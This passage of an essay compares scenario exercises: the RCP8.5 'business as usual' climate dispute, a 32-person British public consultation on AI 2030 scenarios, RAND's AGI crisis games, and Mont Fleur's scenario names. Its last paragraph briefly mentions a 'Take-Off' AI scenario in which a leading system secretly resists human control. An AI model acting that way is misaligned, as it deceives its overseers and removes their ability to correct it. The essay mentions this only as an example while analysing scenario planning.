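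This confusion is easy because "business as usual" can mean a world with no climate policy, a world in which today's policies and trends continue, or the most likely future. RCP8.5 can be a fair picture of the first without being the third. The set also had no pathway labelled as current policy, so researchers who wanted a baseline had to choose one of the four. The highest was convenient because the effects of warming are easiest to detect when warming is greatest. The name "RCP8.5" is also awkward in conversation, so people were likely to give the pathway a nickname.

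In *Emissions*, a comment in *Nature*, Hausfather and Peters (2020) asked people to stop presenting the worst case as the most likely outcome and argued that more realistic baselines would lead to better policy. Hausfather had made a similar case a month earlier. According to Mann (2020), in *The STORY about the ‘business as usual’ story is misleading*, that earlier article said that continuing to burn fossil fuels as usual would likely cause about 3 degrees of warming, while people typically cited 3 to 5.

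The choice of baseline changes how much a policy seems to achieve. Suppose a treaty would limit warming to 2 degrees. It would prevent 3 degrees of warming if the baseline is 5 degrees, but only 1 degree if the baseline is 3.

The replies disputed different points. Michael Mann, a climatologist, called the commentary itself misleading. The climate panel had already suggested dropping the phrase, and Gavin Schmidt (2020), also a climatologist, had no objection in *BAU wow wow* but thought that doing so would not achieve much. Schwalm, Glendon and Duffy (2020), in *Reply to Hausfather and Peters*, defended RCP8.5 as neither problematic nor misleading. They had argued earlier that year that it closely matched the world's total carbon dioxide emissions since 2005 and was still useful for planning to the middle of the century.

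Part of this dispute disappears once people specify a date instead of referring to a scenario only by its nickname. A pathway can track emissions well up to 2020, remain usable for 2050 and be a poor guide to 2100. So an engineer designing a drain to last 25 years and an economist estimating damage at the end of the century could reasonably reach opposite conclusions about the same scenario.

Opponents of alarming climate claims also used the mistake. Reason's *Worst-Case 'Climate Porn' Is Counterproductive to Addressing Real Climate Change* reports that the climatologist Judith Curry accused researchers of using RCP8.5 as a baseline for "horrific visions of the future", and that the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. called the results "climate porn". The article also acknowledges a study in which early climate models predicted temperatures well when given actual emissions. An implausible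 emissions scenario therefore does not discredit the physics, but readers who know only the alarming headline may reject both.

None of this shows that RCP8.5 changed a law. People were deeply divided over climate policy long before the pathway existed, and many of those who argued about it would otherwise have argued about something else. But the case does show how a label can outlast the evidence for it. The pathway kept its nickname even after a decade of cheaper renewable energy and new climate policies made steep growth in coal use look less plausible than it had when researchers designed the pathway.

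Later designers responded in stages. In its sixth assessment, the panel linked its emissions scenarios to five stories of how societies might develop and kept a scenario at the old highest level. A group led by the Dutch researcher Detlef van Vuuren made a larger change in the newest set, designed for the next round of climate modelling. The highest scenario in this set has lower emissions than RCP8.5, because the designers consider the old level no longer plausible. A separate medium scenario follows current policies, so people studying extreme risks and people who want a baseline no longer have to use the same pathway. The scenarios also have plain names such as "High" and "Medium", so people don't need to invent their own. The new danger, which Ian Wilson described, is that readers may take "Medium" as the forecast.

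### Thirty-two members of the British public

The British consultation tested how people outside government and the AI industry responded to futures that insiders had written. It involved no negotiators or organised opponents. According to *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024), the Government Office for Science's report on its first AI set, the research company Thinks ran the exercise with support from the government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. Thirty-two members of the public took part. The organisers wanted to know how plausible people found each of the five scenarios, what worried them, and what might lead to a better future.

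Participants agreed that safety mattered more than other factors, such as how capable AI becomes. They found risks tangible and easy to imagine, but the main opportunities harder to grasp and value. They held government and regulators responsible for safe AI and for protecting jobs. They thought companies and other organisations that use AI had to follow the rules and behave ethically to earn the public's trust. The headline findings do not include a ranking of the five futures by plausibility.

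The design of the set could have produced several of these answers. The analysts left out largely benign scenarios so that policymakers would have problems to solve, and people who read five troubled futures will naturally find the risks easier to picture than the benefits. The set also contained no British policy response, so participants unsurprisingly wanted the government to act. The priority they gave to safety may be sincere and widely shared, but an exercise that described at least one good future in full detail would have tested it more fairly.

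Some of the stories did include benefits, so the stories cannot be the whole explanation. In "AI Disrupts the Workforce", AI scored 5 out of 5 for safety and businesses did well. People may find a lost job easier to picture than a gain in productivity, as the pessimistic statements about jobs in the experiment by Battiston and colleagues also suggest. The consultation had no comparison group, so it cannot separate the effect of the scenario set from what people already thought.

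Thirty-two people are also too few to represent a country. Even if they had been a random sample and had all agreed, about one Briton in eleven could still have disagreed, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. GO-Science admits that the work was smaller and faster than it should have been, because the analysts wrote the scenarios for an international AI summit in November 2023. Experts told the office that developing safety rules would require a large public deliberation.

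The agreement on safety also leaves the hardest choices open. GO-Science lists three questions about what a good future would be on which people disagree: whether anyone should be able to download powerful models, how fast development should go, and who should benefit. Participants in a consultation who agree on safety may still disagree on a law. One might want models kept private so that criminals cannot use them, while another might want them published so that independent researchers can find their faults.

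### RAND's crisis games

In the American exercises, people with experience of government, business and civil society had to make decisions. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* describes a programme of hundreds of simulations about the disruption that advanced AI could cause. *Infinite Potential* (Sytsma and colleagues, 2026), published in November, covers 26 games that RAND ran between April 2025 and May 2026 using two scenarios, called Economic Crisis and Business and Civil Society.

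In other games on the same platform, according to RAND, players usually act as members of the committee of senior officials that advises the American president on national security. They receive a scenario that is both an acute crisis and a sign that AI is about to transform the world. A facilitator playing the national security adviser leads them through what the crisis means and what the government could do about it, and they then recommend a course of action to the president. In the Business and Civil Society games, players instead acted as business and civil society leaders, according to Society Speaks' *अनंत संभावना* (2026), a discussion page about an earlier RAND report.

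Across the two scenarios, players agreed most clearly about jobs. In nearly every game, they warned that AGI could displace whole categories of workers very quickly and overwhelm existing safety nets. Sytsma and colleagues conclude more generally that the disruption could outpace every tool the government has now. They also collected the capabilities and response plans that players thought the country should prepare before such a crisis.

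It is useful to know that so many groups reached the same concern, particularly since participants' recommendations in RAND's 2024 exercises had varied so widely. But a shared scenario removes much of that disagreement by requiring everyone to accept the same facts, which limits what the agreement can show. The games modelled AI that causes severe economic disruption, so a player who thinks AGI would create as many jobs as it destroys could not defend that view for long without rejecting the premise. Nearly all of the 26 groups worried about disruption, but each had received one of two stories about it, so much of their agreement may have come from the writers' choice of scenarios.

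The 26 games were not independent tests, because they shared a platform, a sponsor and two scenarios. The agreement is also mostly about the problem. A union leader and a chief executive can both expect mass unemployment but disagree about whether to tax automation, slow it down or pay for retraining.

Role-play also makes the results harder to interpret, because a lobbyist playing a member of the president's security committee may recommend something her employer would never accept. Playing the role can help her understand how officials think, but her recommendation is weak evidence of what her organisation would support.

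Girven, who co-wrote the November report, describes another Infinite Potential scenario, "Two Moonshots", in which China announces a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within a year while an American company claims to have reached it already and asks Washington for help. Over six runs, even experienced policymakers struggled with the combination of technical and geopolitical uncertainty. What players discuss depends heavily on the premise. A group given this story will probably talk about China, and a group given an economic crisis will probably talk about jobs, so neither discussion shows which problem the players would have put first if they had been free to choose.

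### Who wrote the set, and who could find themselves in it

The four cases differ most in the relation between the people who wrote the scenarios and the people who had to use them.

| | Mont Fleur | Climate pathways | British AI scenarios | RAND games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writers | 22 people, from the liberation movements to business | Climate researchers | Government analysts, with expert advice | RAND |
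| Users | Parties, unions, companies, churchgoers | Scientists, governments, journalists, campaigners | 32 members of the public, besides officials | Players from government, business and civil society |
| A view with no scenario of its own | A slow transition that succeeds | Current policies continue | A largely favourable future | AGI without severe disruption |
| One scenario for the whole? | Flamingos, as a goal | RCP8.5, as a forecast | No sign of it | Each game used only one |

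Mont Fleur was the only case in which people from opposing sides wrote the set and then presented it to their own supporters. This gave some of the messages unusual force, because an audience has more reason to listen when a speaker's conclusion is inconvenient for his own side. Liebenberg, speaking for the mining industry, acknowledged that business would understandably prefer a long transition but warned that it would prolong uncertainty about the next government. The left's own economists gave the warning about overspending. The AI equivalent would be an executive from a leading laboratory presenting the scenario in which secrecy causes an accident, or a campaigner for a pause presenting the one in which delay leads to deaths.

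The British analysts consulted many people, but mostly from a narrower circle. Of the 29 outside experts whom GO-Science thanks by name, six worked for Google DeepMind and none is listed as representing a trade union, although one of the five scenarios was about mass automation. Members of the public could react to the scenarios only after they had been written, and the report does not describe them adding a sixth. This is a reasonable way to prepare material for officials, and the analysts never claimed that the public had approved the set. But an opponent of the government's AI policy would have little reason to accept it as a shared basis for debate.

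Kahane set out conditions for legitimacy based on his experience. The conveners should be widely respected and should appear to favour the process over any particular outcome. The members should have influence in their own communities but need not hold office, and everyone with a stake should see their point of view represented on the team. At Mont Fleur, members took part in a personal capacity, which let them discuss ideas their parties had not endorsed. They also named the scenarios after the conference centre so that the set would belong to the group rather than to any institution.

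One of Kahane's conditions, that members be open-minded and "not fundamentalist", conflicts with the others. It makes for better conversations, but it allows the conveners to leave out the people who disagree most, and those people can later reject the result. In an AI exercise, a convener might consider it fundamentalist to insist that nobody should ever build superintelligence, or that governments should not regulate AI at all. Both positions have supporters who can block a compromise. Inkatha was absent from Mont Fleur, which may have made agreement there easier.

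Being on the team does not guarantee that people will recognise their own view in the finished stories, either. In these scenarios, people could recognise their opponents more easily than themselves. Kahane says the team agreed that several strongly advocated solutions could not work, and he matches socialism with Icarus. But Icarus is about a government that spends more than the country can afford. A socialist who planned to pay for housing with higher taxes on the rich would find his programme either missing or under an unflattering name. Supporters of the white government were also represented by an unflattering figure, the ostrich.

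### Names, and the scenario people remember

The South African names broke the rule that a name should not pass judgement, but they still caught on better than any others in these cases. They were short and funny, and the team introduced them together with the stories, so someone who heard "Lame Duck" on the radio had a fair chance of knowing what it meant. The mockery may have helped, since politicians wanted to show that the unflattering names did not apply to them. The mockery was less risky because the names made fun of several sides. If only the white government's preferred future had been given a silly name, the set would have looked like propaganda.

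RCP8.5 became just as widely known, but as "business as usual", a name that its developers did not control. That name implies that the scenario is probable, and nothing in the code "RCP8.5" corrected the impression. GO-Science kept none of its five 2023 names in the 2026 revision, so an official who had learned to talk about the "AI Wild West" had to start again with "Open Frontier". RAND's title "Economic Crisis" leads players to expect, before the game begins, that it will end badly for the labour market.

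In two of the sets, one scenario also came to dominate the others, with opposite effects. Flamingos was the only Mont Fleur scenario that ended well, and few politicians wanted to publicly oppose inclusive growth. Flamingos gave opponents a shared goal while they still disagreed about how to reach it, though it also drew attention away from other acceptable outcomes. RCP8.5 stood out because it was the most extreme pathway. People who mistook it for a forecast exaggerated what was likely, and their critics used the exaggeration against them.

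AI scenario sets are more vulnerable to the second problem. In the British set of 2026, Take-Off is the easiest scenario to turn into a headline. If progress stays fast for a few years, journalists may start to say the world is heading for Take-Off, although fast progress alone is not evidence that the leading system will secretly resist human control.
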